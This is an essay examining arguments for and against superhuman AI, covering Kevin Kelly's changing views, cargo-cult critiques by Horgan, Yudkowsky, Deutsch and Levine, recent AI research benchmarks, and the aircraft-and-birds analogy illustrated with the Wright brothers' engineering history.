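Kelly's view has changed most on neural networks. In an earlier podcast interview, Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Kevin Kelly*, he said that they had reproduced only one type of thinking, the perception of patterns. When he reread his 1994 book *Out of Control*, he concluded that deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, had "worked much better than anyone predicted", according to Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994* (2026).

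He went further in *Three Modes of Cognition* (Kelly, February 2026), which divides human-like intelligence into knowledge reasoning, world sense and continuous learning. Knowledge reasoning includes answering questions, doing research and perhaps producing new ideas, and he said chatbots already greatly exceeded humans at it. World sense means knowing how physical objects behave, for instance that a ball does not vanish when it rolls behind a sofa. He thought AI had enough of it to drive a car better than a person, but not enough for a household robot. Continuous learning was almost entirely missing. A chatbot that someone had corrected would make the same mistake in its next conversation, whereas even a mediocre employee improves on the job. This lack was his main explanation for why AI had not replaced human workers.

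These objections are much more specific than the ones he made in 2017, when he said that "smarter than humans" was a meaningless concept. He now compares machines with people over a wide range of intellectual work and says which side is ahead. Engineers might also be able to supply the two missing abilities. Kelly did not know whether present neural networks could learn continuously or whether that would require a new design, but he expected AI's abilities to jump suddenly once somebody solved the problem. A person who holds this view may still doubt that superhuman AI is close, but has less reason to call it a myth.

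Kelly has also come closer to the complaint that engineers don't understand what they are building. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (2025), he suggests that intelligence is a compound, like water, and that nobody yet knows its elements. He asked ChatGPT to draft a table of them, and it proposed 49, including several kinds of perception, reasoning and learning. He expects all current theories of intelligence, including his own, to prove badly wrong, and he thinks this ignorance slows AI down but doesn't stop it. He compares AI to electricity, which people used before they could explain it. He says engineers were still making motors without understanding electricity a century ago. That date is at least fifty years too late, since James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetism in the 1860s, but Kelly's point still holds because Michael Faraday had built a simple motor in 1821.

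Kelly's heresy about trade-offs has changed less than the examples he uses for it. In *New Units of Knowledge* (2026) he describes AI as a "magic genie" that does whatever we ask, though it will always have costs and be better at some chores than others. The genie still sounds more capable than a Swiss army knife. In *Slop Style*, a post from November 2026, he admires the music videos that AI agents make from scientific papers. To produce one, an agent has to understand the science, compose the music, write rhyming lyrics, choreograph and direct. Kelly reckons that only a few humans could attempt this, and calls it "a job for a superhuman". The description is playful, and making a good music video is a long way from mastering nearly all intellectual work. But his earlier argument gave little reason to expect that a single system would combine five kinds of expertise well.

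Kelly still rejects the idea of a single huge AI that far surpasses everything else. In an interview for nexxworks' *We need strategic optimism for building a better future*, he called general AI an illusion, yet said that people were building a planetary superintelligence by linking all the world's computers. It would be far beyond our own intelligence, though perhaps slower and less nimble than a small AI. *Swarm Intelligence* (2026) develops the idea by describing a possible world fifty years from now. Countless AIs, some as dim as insects and others mathematical geniuses, work together in the background of everyday life. They hand tasks to one another, check one another's work and build up reputations, and together they can do things that none of them can do alone. Kelly thinks this is more likely than a single giant mind, but he gives no more evidence for it than he found in 2017 for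 the believers' scenario.

The swarm would also take over much of the work that his comparison with industrial machines had left to people. Someone has to decide whether to use a crane or a lathe, but these AIs would divide the work among themselves. Kelly expects people to manage the swarm somewhat as gardeners manage a garden, putting up fences and encouraging whatever grows well. If the swarm outperformed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, it would be superhuman AI, even though no single machine in it had done so.

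## The objection that engineers copy the form of a brain without understanding it

Kelly accused believers of waiting on faith. Other critics use the cargo-cult comparison to accuse engineers of building things that look like brains without knowing what makes a brain work. These critics agree about little else. One thinks AGI could be a single idea away, and another became famous for warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

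### Palm-frond planes and glazed lead

The science journalist John Horgan made the comparison most directly, around 2010, in his Scientific American article *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski had written that reverse-engineering the brain was becoming plausible, and described two simulations running on supercomputers. One, from IBM, had about as many neurons as a cat's brain. The other, from the Blue Brain Project, modelled its neurons in much more detail. Neither simulation received sensory input or controlled muscles, and their signals resembled those of a brain asleep or having an epileptic seizure. Horgan compared them to the planes that Melanesians built from palm fronds, and to the plastic brains that neuroscientists keep on their desks.

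He thought the simulations failed because neuroscientists "don't know what to include in a simulation and what to leave out". Most of them treated the neuron as the brain's basic part and the pulse as its basic signal. Enthusiasts counted the pulses, estimated that the brain performs about a quadrillion operations a second, and predicted that computers would soon match it. But a brain may also process information inside its neurons or across large groups of them, and its codes may change with experience, so the estimate may leave out part of the brain's work.

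Horgan judged the two simulations fairly, since they could do nothing that a waking brain does. He said the prophecies of an artificial brain might come true someday, but that there was "no reason to believe them now".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who later warned about AI killing everyone, criticized reasoning from surface resemblance in a 2008 blog post called *Failure by Analogy*. He imagined an alchemist who puts lemon glaze on a lump of lead because gold is yellow. The lead turns yellow but is still lead. He thought neural network enthusiasts were making the same mistake when they argued that their program should become intelligent because, like the brain, it is a huge web of connected units. He asked why they never compared their networks to an earthworm's brain, which is also a web of neurons.

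Yudkowsky asked whether people who calculate the brain's computing power, and expect a computer of equal power to think, could justify their number to someone who had never seen a brain. An aircraft designer can explain what a wing does without mentioning birds. If their only argument for the number is that brains have that much computing power, they do not know what the power is for.

A second post, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, was about people who hoped to build AI without finding out how intelligence works. Some planned to give a computer enough knowledge, some to run the best neural networks on very powerful machines, and some to wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet. Yudkowsky scorned all these plans, but he granted that engineers could succeed without understanding intelligence if they duplicated a brain exactly, or if they had enough time to evolve an AI by natural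 selection.

### A missing theory or an engineering problem

Deutsch is more confident than Horgan both that engineers can build a mind, which he thinks the laws of physics guarantee, and that they are going about it the wrong way. In his essay for the Oxford Martin School, he wrote that research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. AGI usually means AI that can handle any intellectual task a person can, but Deutsch's standard is the ability to create new explanations, which he believes people have and apes lack.

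He takes his account of that ability from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by guessing, criticizing their guesses and keeping whatever survives, rather than by extracting theories from observations. A contributor to *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, an online discussion of the essay, gave an example of why patterns alone are not enough. Someone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has might equally expect the year to keep beginning with 19. Only someone who knows why the sun rises and how calendars work can tell which pattern will last.

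Deutsch (2019) applied the same point to Bayesian updating, the mathematical rule for adjusting confidence in an idea as evidence comes in. The rule can help a machine choose between guesses it already has, but it cannot supply a new one. He therefore thinks programmers cannot reach AGI by improving programs at their present tasks, "no matter by how much" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *Artificial General Intelligence*, 2013). His example was Watson, the IBM system that won a television quiz. He compared hoping for this to expecting skyscrapers to fly if people built them tall enough.

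Deutsch nevertheless thought the answer might be close. Humans can create explanations and chimpanzees can't, so he reasoned that the cause must lie in the relatively few places where their DNA differs. He concluded that perhaps "just a single idea" was missing. This shows at most that the step from an ape's brain to a human one is short. A programmer may need only a few lines to add a remarkable feature to a large program, but those lines don't help someone who doesn't have the program. Evolution also produced creative minds without a theory of creativity, so such a theory cannot be strictly necessary for producing them.

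Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, answered Deutsch the same year. He agreed that AGI was possible but denied that bad philosophy was holding it up. He blamed weak hardware, a shortage of money, and the difficulty of combining many separate AI methods so that they would help one another. Later progress supports his first two explanations. Machines have gained many abilities from bigger computers and budgets, without anyone first settling the philosophy of science. His plan for combining methods contributed much less. Deutsch can still say that none of these abilities is the one he meant.

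SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Deutsch later met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. They discussed whether a language model might solve quantum gravity, the century-old problem of reconciling gravity with quantum physics. Altman asked about a future model that solved the problem and could explain why it had chosen it and how it had found the answer. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed this would convince him. So he would accept that a machine was a general intelligence because of what it had done, even if its makers still had no theory of creativity.

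The physicist Edlyn Levine makes a different objection from Deutsch's in *Cargo Cult AI* (2023). She writes that neural networks are very good at finding things that occur together but cannot reason about causes, and that people who trust them may end up like the islanders of the popular story, who thought that runways brought planes. In her version, the cargo cultists are the machines and their users rather than the engineers. Like Deutsch, she expects no AGI until somebody invents a new kind of algorithm.

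### Two claims in one argument

Put together, the critics' reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Something about brains causes them to be intelligent.
2. Nobody knows what it is.
3. Engineers who do not know it can copy only what they can see, such as a web of connections or a fluent way of talking.
4. A machine can have all these visible features and still lack whatever causes intelligence.
5. So a machine's resemblance to a brain is no reason to expect it to be intelligent.
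6. So engineers will not build an intelligent machine until they understand intelligence.

The first four steps give good support to the claim that resemblance is no evidence of success, but no support to the claim that success requires understanding. A horse may win even if someone bet on it for a worthless reason, such as liking its name.

Even the claim about resemblance is slightly too strong. Crows, octopuses and people are very distantly related, yet all of them solve problems with a mass of connected neurons. Trees and rocks, which have no neurons, do not solve problems. This made networks of simple connected units worth trying, but it did not guarantee that they would work or indicate how large or clever they would become.

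The claim about understanding is much weaker, because evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. This is why Yudkowsky had to grant that artificial evolution would work. Of the three kinds of understanding described earlier, evolution had only the test. Animals that coped with their surroundings left more descendants than those that did not. The bakers who knew nothing about yeast also managed with only a test.

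A critic can fairly reply that evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and a whole planet. The argument is then about how much time and resources the search takes. Imagine a thief who knows only that a lock will open when every dial is right. If it has three dials with ten numbers each, he can try all thousand combinations in an hour and a half, at five seconds each. With ten dials, he would need more than fifteen hundred years. But if each dial clicks at the right number, he needs at most a hundred tries, and he still does not have to know how the lock works.

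Whether engineers can do without a theory of intelligence therefore depends on how much they can learn from each failure. If a test showed only that a system was not yet intelligent, they would have no more guidance than with the silent lock. Yudkowsky and Deutsch wrote as though engineers were in that situation, but neither showed that they were.

### Whether Yudkowsky was wrong about neural networks

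Within a few years of Yudkowsky's posts, neural networks began to succeed at one task after another. His readers have argued ever since about whether he had wrongly dismissed the technology.

Yudkowsky's defenders say he attacked a bad reason for confidence and made no forecast. Networks did not become capable because they look like brains. They also needed the right task and an enormous amount of data, and the same network trained only on chess games could not discuss anything else. The networks of 2008 could do little. Yudkowsky said that duplicating a brain or evolving an AI was sure to work, which is not the same as saying that everything else was sure to fail. He was also worried about safety. When people marvelled that networks solved problems in ways nobody understood, he answered that it is bad not to know how your AI works. In a paper from the same year, he wrote that neural networks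 had grown in power over the decades and complained that nobody could see how they made decisions.

Yudkowsky's critics say that anyone reading his posts in 2008 would have concluded that neural networks were a dead end. He mocked people for calling them revolutionary after they had failed for thirty years to produce real AI. He wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds magically do it. The network he did praise had about twenty neurons and controlled a robot, and its designers had written a separate equation for each neuron and knew exactly what it did. The networks that later succeeded were the opposite, large and opaque, and he would hardly have written all this if he had expected such networks to work.

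A few defenders have suggested that he did expect it but kept quiet to avoid encouraging dangerous research. There is no evidence for this, and if that had been his aim, it would have been easier not to write about neural networks at all.

The defenders seem right that his argument proves only that resemblance to a brain is no evidence that neural networks will work, which leaves open whether they will. But the critics also seem right about what he expected, because he wrote as though neural networks would very probably fail. He based this on their poor record up to then and on his conviction that a builder needs a theory. Their record soon changed, and he had not argued for the conviction.

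Yudkowsky still thinks that people could understand intelligence. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page on the website for his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives several reasons, including the very poor record of scientists who declared things beyond explanation. It also says that researchers are still far from understanding intelligence. The critics of 2008 had expected this lack of understanding to keep the machines from working.

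### Machines that run experiments

Levine's claims are more specific than the other critics', so they are easier to test. Her main example is astronomy. Johannes Kepler found three laws that describe how planets move, and Isaac Newton later found laws that cover both a planet and a falling apple. Levine argues that a neural network trained on the observations Kepler used would predict where the known planets will be, but would not help with another planetary system and would never search for the cause of the planets' motion.

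Levine also asks applicants for her research jobs whether one can hear the shape of a drum. Most say yes, given enough recordings to train a network on. In the 1990s mathematicians proved that two drums of different shapes can make the same sound, so no collection of recordings could be used to tell them apart. Levine adds that her candidates can quickly learn to think such problems through, but that AI "is not there yet". She also cites a network that learned to associate pneumonia with a metal token that hospital staff had placed on patients before the X-ray.

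These are good examples of what goes wrong when a network can only look at data that others collected. But scientists usually find causes by changing something and seeing what happens, and AI systems can now do that too. Her further point, that no amount of data would let a network predict chance events or chaotic systems, is also true of human physicists.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems do AI research, using eight open-ended problems such as choosing the data for training a language model. The AI being tested proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported back, and the AI decided what to try next. It had forty hours on one powerful chip. Twenty-four hired human experts, some from leading AI companies, worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3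 times as efficient as that standard, meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Because there were only eight problems, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

GPT-4, the model Levine was writing about, scored 0.03 on the same scale, so her low opinion of the systems of 2023 was reasonable. But she wrongly attributed their weakness to a limit on what neural networks can ever do. She wrote that testing hypotheses "is not within the scope of neural networks", and three years later neural networks were doing it more efficiently than experts. Levine could reply that companies have since changed their training methods, which is the sort of innovation she asked for. But she can't dismiss the result on the grounds that the machines merely learned the scientific method from people, since she says herself that people have to learn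 it too.

Part of her complaint is still valid. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. This resembles the carelessness Feynman criticized in the rat experiments.

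Other researchers have found similar weaknesses. *rTaste* (2026), a study in which AI agents read a paper and choose what to test next, cites earlier findings that such agents are poor at judging when they have enough evidence. *SciPredict* tested whether models could predict the results of experiments. They were right between 14 and 26 per cent of the time, against about 20 per cent for human experts. Even when the models were very confident, they were right no more than about 20 per cent of the time, so a scientist could not use their confidence to decide which predictions to leave untested.

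The evidence on whether the machines are inventive is less clear. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI compare 540 of the models' final solutions with the published literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods, a few modified a known method, and none contained a wholly new component. None of the human experts' solutions contained one either, perhaps because forty hours on a single chip is too little for anyone to invent much. The comparison therefore does not support Deutsch's view that people have a creative ability that the machines lack.

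*TasteVal* was also easier than real research in that the models could see a score after each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to rule out chance. The humans did not try this version, so nobody knows how much their efficiency would have fallen. AI agents also struggle with longer projects. In Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026), the best agent often completed 60 to 70 per cent of the steps between a research idea and a written report, but it completed every step without a mistake on only 3 per cent of tasks.

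Most importantly, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, and Levine and Deutsch think science begins with the choice of a question. That choice is hard to grade. When Anthropic, which makes Claude, built a test from experienced researchers' preferences between research proposals, it estimated that other researchers would agree with the answers only 77 per cent of the time. None of these tests required a machine to notice, as Newton did, that the moon and an apple pose the same problem.

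### Minds too complex for mathematics

Horgan, Yudkowsky, Deutsch and Levine all accept that people might build an intelligent machine one day. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith deny it in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. William Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) sets out their argument. They say the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and mind in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. But the brain is a complex system, and they argue that no mathematics can predict a complex system well enough. They conclude that AGI, and therefore superhuman AI, is impossible.

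By a complex system they mean one whose behaviour depends on more of its history than the last step or two, and which nobody can describe with averages without losing information. Turbulent water is one of their simplest cases. They argue that any approximate model of such a system will drift away from reality exponentially. They put AGI in the same class as a perpetual motion machine.

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who worked at the same university as Smith, answers that they confuse what is logically impossible with what existing methods cannot do. Logic rules out a program that can always tell whether another will stop, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of that kind. They show that existing methods fail, then cite Feynman and the physicist Werner Heisenberg for the view that no sufficiently radical new mathematics will appear. People could have said the same about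 the study of motion just before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus. The comparison with perpetual motion has the same weakness. Rapaport quotes a 2007 reply by Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin that well-established physical laws count against perpetual motion, whereas AGI "appears by all known science to be quite possible".

He also asks why the model has to be so accurate. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable. People manage with a sketchy and partly mistaken picture of the world, and they could hardly act if they had to attend to everything in it. A balloonist does not need to know where each atom of gas is. Engineers build steam engines and computers, although Landgrebe and Smith list both among the things that mathematics cannot fully analyse.

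The exponential drift would make it impossible to predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday. But an emulation of her, like the emulated chemist described earlier, could reason as well as she does while having different thoughts.

Landgrebe and Smith also claimed that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. By July 2023 Rapaport was writing that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, although he denied that it understood what it was saying.

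Landgrebe and Smith's weakest premise is that emulating a brain is the only way to reach human-level AI. Rapaport compares them to someone who argues that people can't reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder, and no ladder is long enough. He thought neural networks would need help from programs that reason with explicit rules, and he may have underestimated what the networks could do alone. But he doubted only one method, and engineers can settle that doubt by trying it. Landgrebe and Smith would have to rule out every method, including those that don't copy the brain.

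## The reply from aircraft and birds

Defenders of superhuman AI often cite aircraft as an example of engineers outdoing nature by a different method. Aircraft fly faster than any bird and carry far heavier loads, yet they have no feathers and do not flap their wings, and the people who built the first ones could not have fully explained how a bird flies. So engineers may be able to outperform the brain without copying or fully understanding it.

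The claim that AI must fail because its makers neither copy nor understand the brain assumes that nobody can outdo a natural system without copying or understanding it. Aircraft are a counterexample. They remove this reason for pessimism, but they don't show that AI will succeed. They show that engineers can achieve some natural abilities by a simpler route, and intelligence may or may not be one of them.

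Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford gave an early and full version of the reply in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). They were attacking the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. They wrote that making a useful machine seem more human is like gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Some early inventors did add beaks, and Hayes and Ford do not mock them, because nobody then knew how birds fly, and the beak might have been what kept birds steady. They argue that progress came when inventors gave up imitation and worked on separate goals such as lift and steering. Ford (2019) repeated that the Wright brothers asked about lift, stability and turning, and ignored flapping and feathers. Kelly's "alien flying" is the same idea.

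### Why a complex brain proves little

A critic may answer that the brain is far more intricate than anything engineers can build, so matching it must take a very long time. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the history of flight against this argument in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). Kokotajlo was writing about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the whole world. Such AI could fall well short of superhuman AI, and very good research tools might be enough.

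He imagines a debate between Shorty, who expects such AI soon, and Longs, who does not. Shorty says that brains are giant neural networks, and that once engineers can train a network as large as a brain for as long as a human lifetime, they should need only a few more years to work out the details. Longs points to the familiar differences in learning and chemistry, and adds that brains can reorganise themselves after injury.

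Kokotajlo then moves the conversation to the late nineteenth century. Shorty expects a flying machine soon after engines produce as much power for their weight as a bird's muscles do. Longs objects that birds flap, that a diagram of bones and muscles leaves out the air seeping between the feathers, and that birds can grow new feathers. Birds do differ from aeroplanes in all these ways, but the differences didn't stop people from building aeroplanes.

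Kokotajlo's explanation is that evolution tends to produce complex and efficient bodies even where a simple, wasteful design would work. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, so natural selection favours clever wiring in a small skull. A much longer childhood would give the young more time to learn but also more chances to be eaten, so selection favours inborn instincts. Evolution tries out millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so finding clever tricks takes few extra resources. Some of the brain's complexity may also have nothing to do with ability. A brilliant animal with no interest in mating would leave no descendants, so part of the brain has to supply the right desires. Kokotajlo concludes that his brain would look the same even if transformative AI required only a simple network ten times as large.

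An observation is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that brains are certain to be complex if intelligence requires complexity, and 95 per cent likely to be complex even if it does not. Someone who is 50 per cent confident that intelligence requires complexity should become only about 51 per cent confident after learning that brains are complex. The 95 per cent figure is invented, and a person who thinks evolution often produces simple designs would choose a lower one. But even a mosquito is extremely intricate, so Kokotajlo is probably right that the figure is high.

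Kokotajlo accepts that an argument from something brains have and AI lacks can work, but the critic has to show that AI needs the missing property and that engineers will not find a way to supply it soon after they have enough computing power. His example is that people learn from far less data than neural networks do. By itself this proves little, because aeroplanes use far more energy than birds and still fly. The argument would be stronger if the critic could show that a slow learner would make too many expensive mistakes while learning to run a company, and that larger networks would not learn fast enough either. Kokotajlo thought this version was good but was not convinced. He suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible argument against aeroplanes based on energy efficiency or steering. Aeroplanes turned out not to need energy efficiency, and steering was easier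 than it had looked.

### Engines and muscles

Kokotajlo guessed that nobody could build a working aeroplane until engines were light and powerful enough, and then looked for evidence. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for engines from the period. Their power-to-weight ratio rose over time, and the first aeroplanes flew at about the point where it matched that of bird muscle. Kokotajlo had heard that the Wrights succeeded because they studied birds and experimented patiently. He concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but that the decade of its invention depended on engines.

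The figures are rough. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines, the figure for birds comes from a single species, and many of the steam-engine figures include the weight of a whole locomotive. Kokotajlo called the precedent "weak evidence". He thought it would be much stronger if a survey of other attempts to engineer what nature already does showed that flight was typical. He gave no argument in the essay that the size of a network and the length of its training are to AI what engine power was to flight.

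The career of Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, tests the theory about engines. The engine of his full-sized aircraft weighed only 2.4 pounds per horsepower, the best ratio in the world until 1906, according to Google Arts & Culture. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, Orville and Wilbur Wright write that they had planned for an engine of up to 200 pounds and that theirs gave about 12 horsepower. At 200 pounds, it would have weighed about 17 pounds per horsepower, so Langley's engine had roughly seven times as much power for its weight. His aircraft nevertheless plunged into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and collapsed in midair on 8 December, according to Monash University. The Wrights flew nine days later. The curator Peter Jakab told Smithsonian Magazine that Langley believed an aircraft needed less power the faster it flew, which is wrong. Langley also gave his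 pilot poor controls and misjudged the stresses on a large machine.

Kokotajlo can accept all this, since he says that extra power makes a good design easier to find, not that it would rescue a bad one. With engines a hundred times stronger, an inventor could bolt rotors to a crude frame and fly. But a good design can also make up for a weak engine. The Wrights later realised that their engine gave less than half the power it should have, and they flew with it because their wings, propellers and controls were so good.

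Culick (2003), an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, supports Kokotajlo about the timing in *The Wright Brothers*. He writes that recent engines had "practically solved" the problem of power, and that someone else would have invented the aeroplane if the Wrights had not. Wilbur Wright said much the same about engines in 1901, noting that a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground in 1893. By that reckoning, inventors had enough power about ten years before anyone flew. Shorty allows only a few years to work out the details, which for the aeroplane included how to steer.

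### What the Wrights took from birds

The brothers copied more from birds than people who give this reply suggest. When they first looked for serious books on flight, they found only works on how birds fly, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899*. In a letter of May 1900 to the engineer Octave Chanute, Wilbur Wright wrote that a buzzard tipped over by a gust twists one wing tip up and the other down, so that it "becomes an animated windmill" and rolls itself level. He told Chanute that his own machine would use this "torsion principle". Culick agrees that Wilbur got the idea of twisting the wings, known as wing warping, from watching birds.

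The Wrights twisted the wings with cables and a frame adapted from a type of bridge. They copied what a buzzard's wing does, but not how it is made. In other ways their machine was very unlike a bird, whose wings lift it and push it forward in the same stroke. The Englishman George Cayley had sketched a fixed-wing aeroplane in 1799 and argued that separate parts of the machine should provide lift and thrust. Culick calls this idea revolutionary for its time.

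Hayes and Ford therefore oversimplify the history when they say that progress began once inventors stopped imitating nature. Even the curve of the Wrights' 1901 wings came from Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot and the author of *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. The designers of neural networks have been just as selective in what they took from the brain.

Wing warping mattered because nobody had yet solved the problem of control. Lilienthal steered by swinging his body, and he died in a crash in 1896. Wilbur estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air over five years of practice. Most other inventors tried to build aircraft that would balance themselves, but the Wrights left the balancing to the pilot, who needed to be able to raise or lower the nose, tilt the wings and turn the nose left or right. In 1901 Wilbur discovered that the wing with more lift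 also had more drag, which swung the nose the wrong way in a turn. A movable rudder corrected this, but the machine still sometimes rolled over while circling, and the brothers did not completely solve that problem until September 1905.

The Wright brothers never fully understood why their aircraft were unstable. Culick points out that they did not write down the equations for an aircraft's rotation. When their machine kept pitching up and down in 1904, they moved its weight backwards, which made the pitching worse. They discovered the mistake within a flight or two and added ballast at the front. More than thirty years passed before anyone found the simple argument for why the weight has to be forward.

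### The wind tunnel and the lift equation

To work out how large their wings should be, the Wrights used the standard equation of the time:

lift = k × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

Here lift is in pounds, speed in miles per hour and area in square feet. The number k, Smeaton's coefficient, is the force of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a one-square-foot flat plate facing it. The lift coefficient is the ratio of a wing's lift to the force on such a plate of the same area, and it depends on the wing's shape and tilt. The Wrights began with the usual value of k, 0.005, and with lift coefficients from Lilienthal's tables. According to NASA, their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had predicted.

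The Wrights first tested Lilienthal's tables with a bicycle wheel laid on its side, on which they mounted a curved surface and a flat plate so that the wind's force on one would balance its force on the other. Wilbur wrote to Chanute in October that the curved surface needed a tilt of 18 degrees, not the 5 degrees expected from Lilienthal's table. The brothers then built a wind tunnel with a balance inside. NASA explains that the balance compared the lift on a small model wing with the drag on a flat plate, and that this ratio is the lift coefficient. Because the same wind acted on both, the Wrights did not have to know k. According to *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel*, they quickly tried more than 200 shapes, then measured nearly 50 of them at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5 degrees.

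Lilienthal's tables were right for wings like his, which were shorter than the Wrights' and had curved outlines. The larger error was in k. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story*, the brothers corrected it to about 0.0033 using measurements from the 1901 glider, not the tunnel. The modern value is 0.00326. The wrong k explains only part of the missing lift, since that error alone would have left the glider with two-thirds of the lift they expected. Wilbur also found that their wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high.

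The equation can be checked against the aeroplane that flew in December 1903. Orville's measurements give a speed through the air of just over 45 feet per second, or about 31 miles an hour. A specification sheet, *1903 Wright Flyer* (2014), lists 62.5 pounds for each horsepower and 1.47 pounds for each square foot of wing. With 12 horsepower, that makes 750 pounds including the pilot, and 510 square feet. In level flight the lift equals the weight, so:

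750 = 0.0033 × 31² × 510 × lift coefficient

The first three numbers on the right multiply to about 1,617, so the wings needed a lift coefficient of about 0.46. With the old value of k, the product is about 2,451, and a coefficient of 0.31 would seem enough.

A designer who trusted the old value would have expected the real wings to lift more than 1,100 pounds, and might have cut them to 337 square feet to save material. At 31 miles an hour, those smaller wings would have lifted about 495 pounds, less than the aeroplane weighed without its pilot.

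This calculation doesn't refer to birds, which was Yudkowsky's point about aircraft designers. But it does rely on principles, such as the rule that doubling the speed gives four times the lift. The equation condenses many measurements into a rule that was enough to design a wing, though it does not explain why a curved wing produces lift.

### How much understanding each inventor needed

Other inventors flew with much less theory. Joseph and Étienne Montgolfier, who launched the first hot-air balloons in 1783, thought that smoke lifted them. In fact, the balloons rose because hot air is less dense than the cold air around it. The brothers had no floating animal to copy and were wrong about the principles, but they knew how to test a balloon, because anyone could see whether it went up. Acting on the wrong theory also worked, since a fire that makes smoke makes heat too.

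Ships' propellers are a similar case. The Wrights hoped to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers, but found that the engineers had used them for a century with only rules of thumb. A shipbuilder could try one propeller after another and keep the best, so he could manage by testing alone. The Wrights could not run a long series of trials, so they spent months working out the principles, sometimes arguing until each had adopted the other's view. Their first propellers, designed entirely by calculation, turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Langley had managed.

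To work out control, the brothers needed one part of the birds' example, the way a buzzard twists its wings, and a great deal of testing. They made nearly a thousand glides in the autumn of 1902 alone. Most of their mistakes did little damage. On the first day of gliding in 1901, Wilbur stalled twice, apparently because he misunderstood how the air pressure on a wing shifts as the wing tilts. Both times the glider settled on the sand undamaged, and he corrected his understanding. Langley, by contrast, put a man aboard a full-sized machine only twice, and it crashed both times.

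The reply is right that engineers can build aircraft without fully understanding a natural flyer, since none of these inventors did. But this doesn't show that engineers can always do without principles. The Wrights needed some because testing propellers was expensive, and the thief with the silent lock would need them too because he also can't easily rely on trial and error. We can't determine from the history of flight whether AI is more like the balloon or the propeller.

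### What aircraft still cannot do

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (2018), wrote that people constantly made the flight argument to him. He granted that human-level AI may not need to work much like people do. But he pointed out that aircraft have never given us personal flight. We still can't fly up from the ground and perch in a tall tree, or take off wherever we like without a large and noisy machine. "A little more bird would not be all bad," he wrote. He noted that engineers still learn from birds, whose flight has influenced the upturned wingtips of modern jets.

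Brooks's complaint is more damaging than it sounds, because superhuman AI is defined as AI that exceeds us at nearly all valuable tasks. After more than 120 years of aircraft, nobody has built a "superbird" that outdoes birds at nearly every kind of flying. Aircraft fly faster and higher than birds and carry heavier loads, but Hayes and Ford themselves doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch or scoop a swimming fish from the sea. The precedent therefore better supports the prediction that AI will far exceed us at some valuable tasks than the prediction that it will exceed us at nearly all of them.

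A defender can reply that airlines never wanted aircraft that could perch. Engineers worked on speed and load because customers would pay for them, and people will pay for almost every kind of intellectual work. This argument is reasonable, but it is about money and effort, and the history of flight does little to support it.

*Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*, a 2022 satire by Guzey, mocks complaints like Brooks's. It claims that birds are the only known "general flight" machines and that no plane can match them. An eagle can throw a goat off a cliff, and a cuckoo chick can push its rivals' eggs out of a nest, while planes only do well on "flight benchmarks" such as speed and height. The satire concludes that carrier pigeons' jobs are safe and that the birds may retrain as supervisors of planes. It also claims that the fastest aircraft flaps its wings 0.3 times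 a second. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote parts of the piece.

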